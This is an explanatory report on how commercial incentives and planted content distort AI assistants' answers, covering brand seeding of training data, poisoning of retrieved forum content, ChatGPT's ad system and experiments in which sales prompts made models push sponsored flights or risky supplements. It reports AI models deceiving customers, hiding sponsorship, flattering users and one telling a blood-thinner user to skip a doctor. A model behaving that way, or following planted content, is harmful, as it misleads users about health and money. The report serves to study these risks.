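# How commercial incentives and planted content distort the information AI systems deliver

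## How an assistant's answer is made and where it can be distorted

An AI assistant is a computer system that answers users in natural language, with or without searching the web first. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and the AI summaries above Google's search results serve a similar purpose. People ask these systems about symptoms, products, news and money, and get a single answer instead of the page of links a search engine would give them. The provider, the company that trains or operates the assistant and earns money from it, often has a stake in what that answer contains. So do companies, governments and others who publish on the web, because assistants learn from web pages and look up information in them.

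*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about four in ten used them to search for information. Six in ten said they read AI summaries in search results. Good Morning America's coverage of the survey reported that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 20% asked them about diet and fitness. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 24% of respondents across six countries used AI weekly to seek information, more than double the share a year earlier.

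The companies' own figures are larger and harder to interpret. OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, of whom more than 100 million pay, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Roughly eleven in twelve users therefore bring in no subscription money. OpenAI also says ChatGPT's search-like queries equal about a fifth of Google's volume. Southern (2026) notes in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that this count includes every question that sends ChatGPT to the web. OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two companies, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Google claimed more than 2.5 billion monthly users for its AI summaries in May 2026, Search Engine Journal reported.

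### From training data to the screen

Suppose someone asks an assistant which supplement to buy for joint pain. One standard for judging the answer comes from *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2025). Two physicians on the research team reviewed the evidence that Japan's National Institute of Health and Nutrition has compiled on thirty popular supplements, and judged only turmeric and hyaluronic acid effective for joint pain. They did not judge glucosamine effective, though it is widely sold for joints. Other physicians might disagree about particular supplements, but a careful answer would still have to be modest about what supplements can do for joint pain.

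The answer starts with the training data, the text a model learns from before its release. Developers gather enormous quantities of it from web pages, books and other sources. The training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word of each passage. The procedure doesn't mark which sentences are true. If thousands of pages mention glucosamine next to "joint pain", the model learns to associate the two, whether rheumatologists or shops wrote the pages.

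The provider has the most control over training data, since it decides which text to collect and which to filter out. But outsiders can publish material hoping it will be collected. In an article from CUHK Business School, Liao Chenxi, a marketing scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes how brands do this. A brand covertly produces "top ten" articles that dwell on its own products, or posts a question on a forum and answers it from a second account. The brand wants models to associate the consumer's question with its product. Planted text works slowly because it can affect only models trained after it went online, but deleting the page does not remove its effect on a model that has already learned from it.

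After this first stage, a model is good at continuing text but rather poor at answering questions, so the provider uses feedback training to improve its answers. People, or other models used in their place, score or compare sample answers, and the provider adjusts the model towards the kind that scored well. If the raters prefer a warm, confident recommendation to an admission that the evidence is thin, the model will drift towards giving such recommendations. Researchers call the result sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and in 2025 it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model. Outsiders have little access to this stage, except as users whose ratings the provider may choose to count.

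Before the model processes the question about joint pain, it processes the system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that the user normally does not see. The operator may be OpenAI or Google, or it may be a supplement shop that rents a model and puts its own name on the chat window. Such a shop also counts as a provider, since it runs an assistant and earns money from it.

In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how a shop's instructions affect the way an AI assistant treats customers. They wrote 32 scenarios, including seven about health supplements. Each scenario had a price list on which the more profitable products were riskier for the customer. They ran every scenario under five system prompts, ranging from a neutral one to one that named revenue as the only metric and forbade caveats that might put off a buyer. One model played the customer, and another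 scored each conversation from 1 (the assistant protected the customer) to 10 (it complied fully with harmful instructions). Under the neutral prompt, the average score across eight models was 1.08. Under commercial pressure, six of the eight scored 7 or higher in 17 to 41% of scenarios. Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and advised against asking a doctor.

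The experiment shows that a few lines of text, invisible to the customer, can be enough to turn health advice into a sales pitch. Its failure rates don't measure how often real shops' assistants mislead people, because the simulated customer's job was to probe for failures. GPT-5.2 failed in only 2% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, which could have biased the results, though human raters' scores correlated closely with its own (0.84).

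Many assistants next search for fresh material, a step called retrieval. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, fetches web pages or short snippets from them, and adds that text to the model's input alongside the question. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines deep-research agents, which may issue dozens of these queries before writing a report with citations. The provider picks the search engine and can exclude sites, but anyone else can try to get content onto the pages that the search returns.

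Outsiders can plant text without a website of their own, because assistants rely heavily on user-generated content (UGC), meaning pages to which the public can add text, such as forums, wikis and self-publishing platforms. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry analysis of more than four billion citations in which Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, was the most cited domain across ChatGPT, Google's AI summaries and the search assistant Perplexity. An outsider can add a comment to a popular thread on joint pain without access to the search engine or the model. The comment can affect an answer only if the search returns the thread and the model uses the comment. Marketers call the work of improving both chances generative engine optimization (GEO), after search engine optimization. Published research on GEO has found that authoritative wording, quotations and statistics can affect whether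 a page appears in an answer.

Outsiders can most easily distort answers in a data void, a subject with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate the search results. A newly marketed compound is a likely example. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a related worry among experts and journalists that AI search engines fill such gaps with pages written by other AI systems.

Finally, the model composes its answer, and the provider's software displays it with any links, product cards and advertisements the provider adds. Advertisers normally enter at this stage. They cannot control the model through advertising alone, so they must buy influence from the provider. They may buy a labelled box near an answer that the payment does not change, which is what OpenAI promises for advertising in ChatGPT. They may also buy a place in the recommendation itself for a sponsored option, a product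 or service whose seller pays the provider for promotion or sales. The 2026 essay *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, lists Perplexity, Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus among the assistants that had already tried advertising. It gives the example of a traveller who is told that a certain hotel chain is best and has no way of knowing whether the chain pays for every mention.

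### Distortion and ordinary error

Assistants also make ordinary errors, meaning false statements that nobody deliberately caused. When Liu and colleagues put their supplement questions to Copilot in 2023, its answers matched the physicians' only about a third of the time, with no known tampering. Google's AI summaries once recommended glue in pizza sauce because retrieval had turned up an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. The joke's writer had not written it for machines and gained nothing from the recommendation.

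Distortion is a change in an answer that serves someone other than the user and makes the answer less accurate, complete or useful. It can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A provider whose feedback training produces flattery may sincerely want its users to be well informed, but it still profits when flattered users come back. An answer is also distorted in a shop's favor when an assistant retrieves the shop's ordinary product page, written for human customers, and repeats it as advice on joint pain. Contamination is narrower and covers only material that someone placed in training data or on retrieved pages in order to change what assistants say, so the product page doesn't qualify.

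A single bad answer seldom reveals its cause. If an assistant recommends glucosamine, the cause may be a sales instruction in the system prompt, a planted forum thread, or muddled training data. Researchers therefore compare answers with and without the suspected influence. Petrova and Burden's experiment used a neutral prompt as its baseline. Under that prompt, which told it to put safety first, Mistral Large helped a nineteen-year-old plan a trip to Syria without their parents knowing, in one of the worst transcripts they print. Without the baseline, readers could easily blame the sales instructions for every piece of bad advice.

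### Inside or outside, in training or at the time of the question

The cases of distortion that researchers and journalists have documented or tried to reproduce differ in whether the influence comes from inside or outside the provider, and in whether it acts during training or when the user asks a question.

| | In training | At the time of the question |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the provider** | Feedback training that rewards flattery | Hidden instructions to push a product; paid placement |
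| **Outside the provider** | State media or false documents in the training data | Planted forum comments; paid articles written for retrieval |

Advertisers that pay the provider belong in the top row because they influence answers through its decisions. If the same company instead plants content on a forum, it belongs in the bottom row. The columns mainly affect how quickly a distortion can be fixed. A provider can rewrite a system prompt or block a website within hours, whereas an association in the model's weights may last until the next round of training. Some material belongs in both columns, since a page that an assistant retrieves today can end up in the training data of next year's model. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, could in principle distort answers through either retrieval or training.

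The top and bottom rows do not separate commercial influence from hostile influence, as the supplement trade shows. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that in 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum on supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said that companies selling these products were covertly flooding the forum so that chatbots would pick the posts up. Their account is evidence of an attempt, though not that any chatbot's answer changed. The method is the one a propagandist would use, but the motive is sales. GEO is also often harmless, as when a manufacturer publishes an accurate dosage table and gets cited for it.

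### Why one answer is harder to check than a list

A user who searches for joint pain and gets a list of links sees a hospital, a newspaper and three shops, can tell them apart by their addresses, and notices if they recommend different things. An assistant resolves those disagreements before the user sees the answer, which is written in one even tone and gives no sign of what was left out. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compared AI and traditional results across 2.8 million searches from 2024 and 2025 and found less variety in the AI responses in every category of information.

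Citations are supposed to make up for this. The same work cites a large experiment in which citations raised people's trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study in which few people followed references, though satisfaction was high. ChatGPT's users checked references more than other assistants' users did, but only about 22% hovered over one and about 12% clicked one.

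People seem to behave similarly outside the laboratory. The Pew Research Center tracked almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that they clicked a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits. The questions may explain some of the gap, since searches that trigger a summary may be ones that a sentence can answer.

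People report clicking through to sources more often than tracking data show. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of all respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so that is nearly half of those users. But these users follow the news closely and are describing their own habits, so the tracking data are probably a better guide to how someone shopping for supplements behaves.

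Even diligent users get limited help from an assistant's citations. By opening a link, they will discover whether the assistant invented or misread its source. But if the source is a comment that a supplement company planted, they will only confirm that the assistant reported the comment's recommendation accurately.

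## Advertising in ChatGPT and the promise that ads do not change answers

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a "last resort" for the company's business model. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, places the remark at Harvard in May, while Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026) dates it to October. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would put ads in ChatGPT, and it began testing them in the United States on February 9.

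The most likely reason for the reversal is money. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, links it to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, but most ChatGPT users pay nothing and still cost money to serve.

OpenAI set out the rules of the test in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Only logged-in adults on the Free tier or the $8-a-month Go plan would see ads. Free users could turn ads off if they accepted fewer daily messages. OpenAI would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near "sensitive or regulated topics" such as health, mental health and politics.

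ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, opened a self-service buying tool in May, and had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11. At the end of August, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI reported tens of thousands of advertisers and annualized revenue of $1 billion. By late October the program covered 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

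OpenAI has also introduced new ad formats. In September, it announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. These are chatbots that businesses pay for and users can talk to after clicking an ad. OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier conversation, according to *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026). In October, OpenAI added a visual format, and its illustration in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows the ads on screen while ChatGPT generates an image.

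### How an ad reaches a conversation

Suppose someone on the Free tier asks ChatGPT to plan a Mexican dinner for eight, much like the example in OpenAI's announcement. A grocery company has already set up an ad campaign. On a search engine, it could bid on the words "Mexican dinner". In ChatGPT, it writes "context hints", which describe in ordinary language the conversations where it wants to appear, and it can add phrases to steer towards or away from. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) puts the limit at 280 characters. Deda explains that the hints guide the matching but do not strictly control it.

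When the user's message arrives, one system writes the menu and another looks for an ad. According to EconoTimes's summary of OpenAI's October account, the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then searches for ads whose numbers are close to the conversation's. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and picks candidate ads. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), this model takes several turns into account, so an earlier remark about vegetarian guests could affect which ads it picks. Depending on the country and the user's settings, OpenAI may also draw on past chats.

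Filters then remove ads that are irrelevant, break a policy, duplicate another ad or belong to a campaign that has spent its budget. An auction, not the language model, decides the placement and the price. *LLM Ads Explained* describes it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a simple version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. A kitchenware shop that bids $4 per click with a relevance of 0.5 scores 2.0. The grocer bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9, so it scores 2.7 and wins. It pays only enough to match the shop's score, 2.0/0.9, or about $2.22 per click. The weighting gives advertisers a reason to seek out conversations where their product fits.

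After a last check for unsuitable or late ads, the winner appears in a labelled card below the menu, with a neutral introduction written by another model. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also modify an ad's headlines, resize its images, change its destination links and translate its text.

The grocer later learns how many people saw and clicked the ad, but not which conversations it appeared in or which search queries OpenAI's system wrote to match it. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, reports that OpenAI has no plans to provide that information. The policy protects users' privacy, but it also prevents researchers from reconstructing ad placements from advertisers' records.

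### The promise and its critics

"Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you," OpenAI wrote in January in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), and it has repeated the promise at each stage of the expansion. OpenAI says that the services, models and code that select ads are separate from those that write answers, and that an outage on the advertising side does not delay a reply. If this is accurate, the promise has a technical basis, because an advertiser's bid cannot directly affect an answer.

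Few critics dispute that description of the present system, but they worry more about what OpenAI will do later. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, found the first ads harmless enough, comparing them to the early ads on Google and Facebook, but noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add formats and "build new ways for businesses to interact with consumers". The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* predicts a move towards ads that people do not recognize as ads. Earlier, in December 2025, reports emerged that OpenAI's models could prioritize sponsored content in their responses, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. *How do ChatGPT ads work?*, an anonymous explainer, says OpenAI denied that the mock-ups behind the reports reflected its plans. It also says that the researcher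 Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI two days after the ads launched and set out her objections in the *New York Times*.

*Advertising Will Change AI*, written by dfewer for the Canadian internet-policy clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertising changes a developer's incentives by giving it a second customer, the advertiser, who has more money than the user, and that the developer then starts to optimize its user base for advertisers.

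Advertising could change answers without any ad entering the answering model. Suppose a company has two candidate versions of its assistant that are equally accurate. When a user asks about a blender that has stopped working, one version explains how to replace the fuse and the other suggests buying a new blender. People who talk to the second version click more ads. If the company releases that version because it brings in more advertising revenue, advertising has changed the answer, even though no blender maker asked for the change and the ad system stayed separate from the answering model. Feedback training could have the same effect if the company rewarded answers that preceded a purchase.

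There is no public evidence that OpenAI does either. Its January principles include a pledge not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and to put trust and user experience ahead of revenue. The February announcement refers back to those principles but does not repeat the pledge. Under the same heading, "long-term value", it instead describes how ads help people discover products. Its closing list of what "will always remain true" covers independent answers, private conversations and user control. The change in wording is small and OpenAI has not withdrawn the pledge, but the dropped sentence was the one that most directly addressed how OpenAI chooses what to optimize.

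### What outsiders have measured

Two studies published in August 2026 examined the ads from the user's perspective. One is an academic audit, which puts a fixed set of questions to an assistant and categorizes the responses. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from the response text and mostly promoted a company rather than a particular product.

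Poorer accounts saw more ads. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of receiving an ad were 2% lower. If that relationship holds across a $50,000 difference, the odds for the richer account are a little over a third of those for the poorer one. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, though their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not tell whether the income pattern came from advertisers' targeting, the simulated conversations or OpenAI's own system. If advertising comes to distort answers, the pattern suggests that poorer users could be affected more.

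The other study comes from SE Ranking, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in search engines and AI answers, including one for monitoring ChatGPT ads. It therefore has a commercial interest in persuading companies that these ads matter, though it published its method in useful detail. On July 23, 2026, it collected ChatGPT's answers to 50,006 commercially oriented prompts in the United States, about 2,500 in each of 20 subjects, along with each answer's sources and any ad shown. Deda compares the results with an earlier SE Ranking study that put the same prompts to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

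| | ChatGPT | Google AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an ad | 25.94% | 29.45% |
| Healthcare prompts with an ad | 28.69% | 2.64% |
| News and politics prompts with an ad | 28.76% | 6.8% |
| Ads whose advertiser's site the answer cited | 3.63% | 11.53% |
| Ads whose exact landing page the answer cited | 0.09% | 1.95% |

The 26% applies only to commercial questions. Lurie and her colleagues collected fewer than three ads per hundred conversations, using different prompts and accounts. Every ChatGPT ad in SE Ranking's sample was a single card below the answer.

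SE Ranking calculated how similar each ad was to its prompt and classed 14.35% of the ads as off topic, meaning they were no more similar to their prompts than randomly paired ads and prompts typically were. For instance, a request for dating apps for a serious relationship produced an ad for the clothing retailer Quince.

The healthcare figure is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's rules. In February the company said ads could not appear near health topics, yet in July more than a quarter of SE Ranking's healthcare prompts produced an ad, and only 5% of those ads were off topic. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had limited the exclusion to its test and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. Another is that SE Ranking's healthcare category may include shopping questions that OpenAI does not regard as sensitive.

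### Why separation does not prove independence

Both studies support OpenAI's claim that it keeps ads visibly apart from answers, but they cannot establish that the answers are independent. A newspaper, for example, can print every ad in a box and still drop a critical story about its largest advertiser.

The low overlap between advertisers and cited sources is also weaker evidence than it looks, because there is no baseline to compare it with. If ChatGPT would have cited these companies in 2% of the answers had they bought no ads, the observed 3.63% would mean that advertising had nearly doubled their citations. If it would have cited them in 5%, they were cited less often than expected. Some of the low overlap is unsurprising, since a clothing retailer is unlikely to be cited in an answer about dating apps, and a company that ChatGPT already recommends has less reason to pay for an ad card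 below the answer. The higher overlap in AI Mode doesn't show that Google sells citations either, since well-known sites may be more likely both to advertise and to rank well.

Some kinds of influence would not show up in citations. An answer could favor an advertiser without naming or citing it, by leaving out a cheaper rival or softening a warning.

A better test would compare answers given with and without advertising. Because OpenAI lets free users opt out of ads, researchers could create many similar free accounts, opt a random half out, and ask both halves the same questions. They would record which brands each answer mentions, in what order, and with what drawbacks, and whether it suggests buying anything. They would also need to check that both groups were using the same model. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would be less informative, because subscribers may get different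 models.

Testing whether ads change answers would require large samples, because answers vary from one run to the next. SE Ranking found the advertiser's brand in 4.44% of the answers above its ads. If the rate without ads were 4.4%, detecting a rise to 5.4% would take about 7,300 answers with ads and 7,300 without, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Repeated answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so the number needed would be higher.

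Advertisers could run a second experiment themselves. ChatGPT's ad tools allow geographic targeting, so a company could advertise only in randomly chosen regions, then check whether ChatGPT mentions it more often there than elsewhere. SE Ranking has already bought ads in four countries for its own marketing, so access to the tools is not the obstacle.

Neither experiment would detect the blender problem, because if commercial incentives shape the model that everyone uses, accounts with and without ads will receive the same altered answers. Investigators would need access to OpenAI's decisions to see which measures it used to choose between candidate models, whether those included clicks or purchases, and how the rejected candidates answered. Outsiders could compare current answers with ones saved before February 2026, but OpenAI has since changed its models for many other reasons.

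### The economics of free users

Whether OpenAI will be tempted to weaken the separation between ads and answers depends partly on how advertising and subscriptions affect each other. In a simple model, a user pays for the ad-free plan if avoiding ads and usage limits is worth more to them than the price. Everyone else keeps using the version with ads. Ads therefore earn the provider money from people who would never subscribe and annoy some of the others into subscribing.

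Offering paid plans without ads also removes some of the most valuable customers from the advertisers' audience. SE Ranking's own campaigns produced more than 97,000 ad views and 1,263 clicks but very few sign-ups. Its staff thought this was because their most likely customers, professionals who use AI heavily, tend to pay for ad-free plans. The campaigns lasted only about two weeks and used early tools, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

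Let *x* be how far the provider tilts answers towards advertisers. Revenue is the number of users, *N*(*x*), times the advertising revenue from each, *a*(*x*). A greater tilt raises *a* and, if people notice, lowers *N*. The provider gains from tilting a little further as long as the percentage rise in revenue per user exceeds the percentage loss of users. For example, a tilt that brings in 10% more from each user and drives away 5% of them is profitable. Few people check an assistant's sources, so they may not notice the tilt, and the risk of losing them may be a weak deterrent. A scandal could make that deterrent much stronger, which is presumably one reason OpenAI describes trust as its "North Star".

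OpenAI's advertising targets increase the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports goals of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030. At the end of August, ads were bringing in less than a dollar a year per weekly user, while a year of Go cost $96. Even if everyone on Earth used ChatGPT in 2030, the target would require about $12 in ad revenue per person. OpenAI could reach it without altering answers, by showing more ads or charging more for them. But it has also said it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach users, which are the formats most likely to blur the boundary between ads and answers.

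Other companies have chosen differently. Google extended advertising to its AI summaries on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), and it also shows ads in AI Mode. But it said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. Google can wait because its search engine already earns enormous sums from advertising. Perplexity tried ads and then abandoned them, according to *LLM Ads Explained*. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, ran a Super Bowl commercial that Localogy describes as a swipe at OpenAI's plans. Rejecting ads removes one motive for distortion, but a company funded by subscriptions still profits when its assistant tells people what they like to hear.

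### Ads inside the answer

Researchers have been working on designs that put ads in the answer itself instead of on a separate card. The simplest design generates the answer first, then inserts a sponsored sentence where it fits. The dinner plan, for example, might recommend a brand of tortillas between the shopping list and the recipe. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) is an example of this research. The provider can still label the inserted sentence because it knows exactly which words the advertiser paid for.

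A second design has the model write the advertisement and the answer together. In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026), an auction selects one or more advertisers and may also select unpaid background material. The system then adds the winner's text to the user's question and tells the model to answer in exactly three sentences, mentioning the advertiser once. It tells the model to connect the advertisement and the answer "very naturally", and not to answer first and append the ad afterwards. It also tells the model to concentrate on the question and limit the advertising, but does not tell it to label the mention as paid. The result may well read better than an answer with an ad appended, partly because the reader can't see where the advice ends and the advertising begins.

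An auction could also sell changes to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can change what a model talks about by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened the pattern associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in reply to unrelated questions. For advertising, the model's ordinary activations *h* would become *h* + *α*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*v*₂ and so on, where each *v* is a steering vector for one advertiser's product and each *α* is the strength that the auction awards to that advertiser. The provider could cap the strengths to keep the answers sensible. A weak push might only make the model describe one kind of product somewhat more favorably, without ever naming a brand. No single sentence would contain the ad, so the provider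 could at most label the whole answer.

Both later designs rely on the model to do what the advertiser wants. Experiments with flight bookings have tested how readily models do this when a system prompt favors a sponsored option.

### What US law requires

In the United States, ads must be recognizable as ads. This rule follows from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. In a 2015 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection agency, explained that an ad is deceptive if its format misleads consumers into thinking that it is independent or comes from someone other than the advertiser. The FTC had earlier told search engines to distinguish paid results clearly from ordinary ones. In a 2023 blog post, an FTC attorney applied the same reasoning to generative AI, writing that its output should make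 clear what is organic and what is paid.

OpenAI's labelled card clearly satisfies this rule. An unlabelled brand name in a three-sentence answer probably would not, since a reader would take it for the assistant's own advice. Paid changes to a model's activations would raise the same objection, but an investigator would struggle to detect them from the answer alone. Experiments with people shopping for e-books suggest that labels may also be less effective than the law assumes.

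The rule is much less useful against a model that has learned to recommend new blenders, because no advertiser paid for that answer and there is nothing to label. OpenAI's promise might give the FTC a stronger case, since a company may be deceiving customers about its own product if it says ads do not influence answers when they do. To prove that they do, the agency would need internal records that outside researchers lack.

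## Whether models recommend the sponsored product: the flight-booking tests

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 23 models would recommend an expensive sponsored flight over a cheap unsponsored one. They set up each model as the chat assistant for an imaginary flight-booking website and told it which airlines sponsored the site. Most of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. A month later, in May 2026, Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the tests on twelve models in *Just Ask for a Table* and looked for things a customer could type to get better advice.

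### Seven conflicts of interest

To decide what counts as bad behavior in a sponsored assistant, Wu and colleagues started from the philosopher H. P. Grice's account of cooperative conversation. Grice held that speakers normally follow four maxims. They say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), keep to the point (relevance), and speak briefly and clearly (manner). A sponsored assistant has reasons to break all four. The researchers derived seven situations in which it must favor either the customer or the company:

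1. Two products are equally good, but the sponsored one costs more.
2. The customer asks for an unsponsored product, and the assistant could interrupt with a sponsored one.
3. While describing both products, the assistant could lie about the sponsored one or use flowery language.
4. It could keep quiet about the sponsorship.
5. It could hide a flaw in the sponsored product, such as a high price.
6. The assistant can do a task itself but could send the customer to a sponsored service.
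7. The sponsored service is likely to harm the customer.

Some of these behaviors could be illegal under US advertising rules as well as unhelpful. The FTC has, for example, brought complaints over undisclosed paid rankings and hidden fees.

### Choosing between two flights

In the main test, a customer wants to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model sees two economy flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one costing $1,200 to $1,500 and another costing $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues call the sponsored flight almost twice as expensive, but the midpoint of its price range is 2.25 times the other's. They drew the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that any model's bias toward a particular airline would average out. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and reasoning setting (answering directly or reasoning in writing first).

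The system prompt introduced the sponsors in a single sentence. One version asked the model to "prioritize displaying" their flights, another to "try to guide customers towards" buying them, and a third said company guidelines recommended favoring them. None of the versions forbade the model to recommend the cheaper flight. The wording made no statistically significant difference.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows five of the best-known models, along with results from a second test in which the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight. The first column gives averages across customers and reasoning settings, and the other columns give ranges.

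| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up after the customer chose another | Described it more favorably, if brought up | Did not disclose the sponsorship, if brought up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
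| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

Some of the averages combine very different rates with and without reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the sponsored flight when it reasoned first, so its average of 28% implies a rate of about 56% when it answered directly. Across models, however, reasoning raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to well-off customers by an average of 17.5 percentage points.

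Wu and colleagues also added a sentence telling the model to act only in the customer's best interests. This lowered the rate of sponsored recommendations for many models, though often not to zero. The rate mostly rose for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, often to more than 90%, which is hard to explain.

### Richer and poorer customers

Each request included a line about the customer, such as a neurosurgeon at a teaching hospital or a warehouse worker with long hours. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to privileged customers 64.1% of the time and to disadvantaged ones 48.6% of the time. The gap was 62 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper is inconsistent about how often Gemini 3 Pro recommended the flight to disadvantaged customers, giving 27% in its introduction, 0% in its results and 8% in an appendix. The appendix is probably right, since its rates of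 8% for disadvantaged customers and 65% for privileged ones fit both the 57-point gap and the model's 37% average.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that a wealthy traveler might reasonably pay more for a better airline. That is true of real travelers, but it doesn't explain the gap well, because the sponsored airlines were chosen at random, so the better airline was about as likely to be the cheap one as the expensive one.

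A more serious problem is that the two groups had different reasons to travel. The poorer customers all had urgent problems, such as a relative whose care arrangements had fallen through. Most of the richer ones were taking optional trips, such as going to a concert or on vacation. The 15-point gap therefore reflects both the customer's circumstances and the purpose of the trip.

The replication gives better evidence that a customer's wealth by itself affects recommendations. Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn. At a 1% commission, it recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of customers with $500, 71% of those with $5,000 and 93% of those with $200,000. The first increase is unsurprising because $500 might not buy either ticket, but the rate also rose between the two wealthier groups, who could afford both. All ten open-weight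 models in the replication had higher rates for privileged customers, though the gap was statistically significant in only three of them individually.

### How models weigh the customer against the commission

Wu and colleagues ran a similar follow-up on most of their models, with customers who had between $400 and $200,000 and commissions of 1%, 10% or 20%. They assumed that a model's choice depends on the customer's welfare and the company's revenue, and used logistic regression to estimate how much weight models gave to each.

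A ticket that costs *c* uses up a share *c*/*w* of a customer's wealth *w*. If the two flights are otherwise equally good, taking the sponsored one changes the customer's utility by (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w*, where *c*ₛ is the sponsored price and *c*ₙ the other price. The company earns a commission of *r* × *c*ₛ on the sponsored flight and none on the other. The probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight is then

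*P* = σ(*α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

The expression in brackets is the log-odds, and σ converts it to a probability. The baseline *α* is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, *β* is the weight on the customer's utility, and *γ* is the weight on the company's utility.

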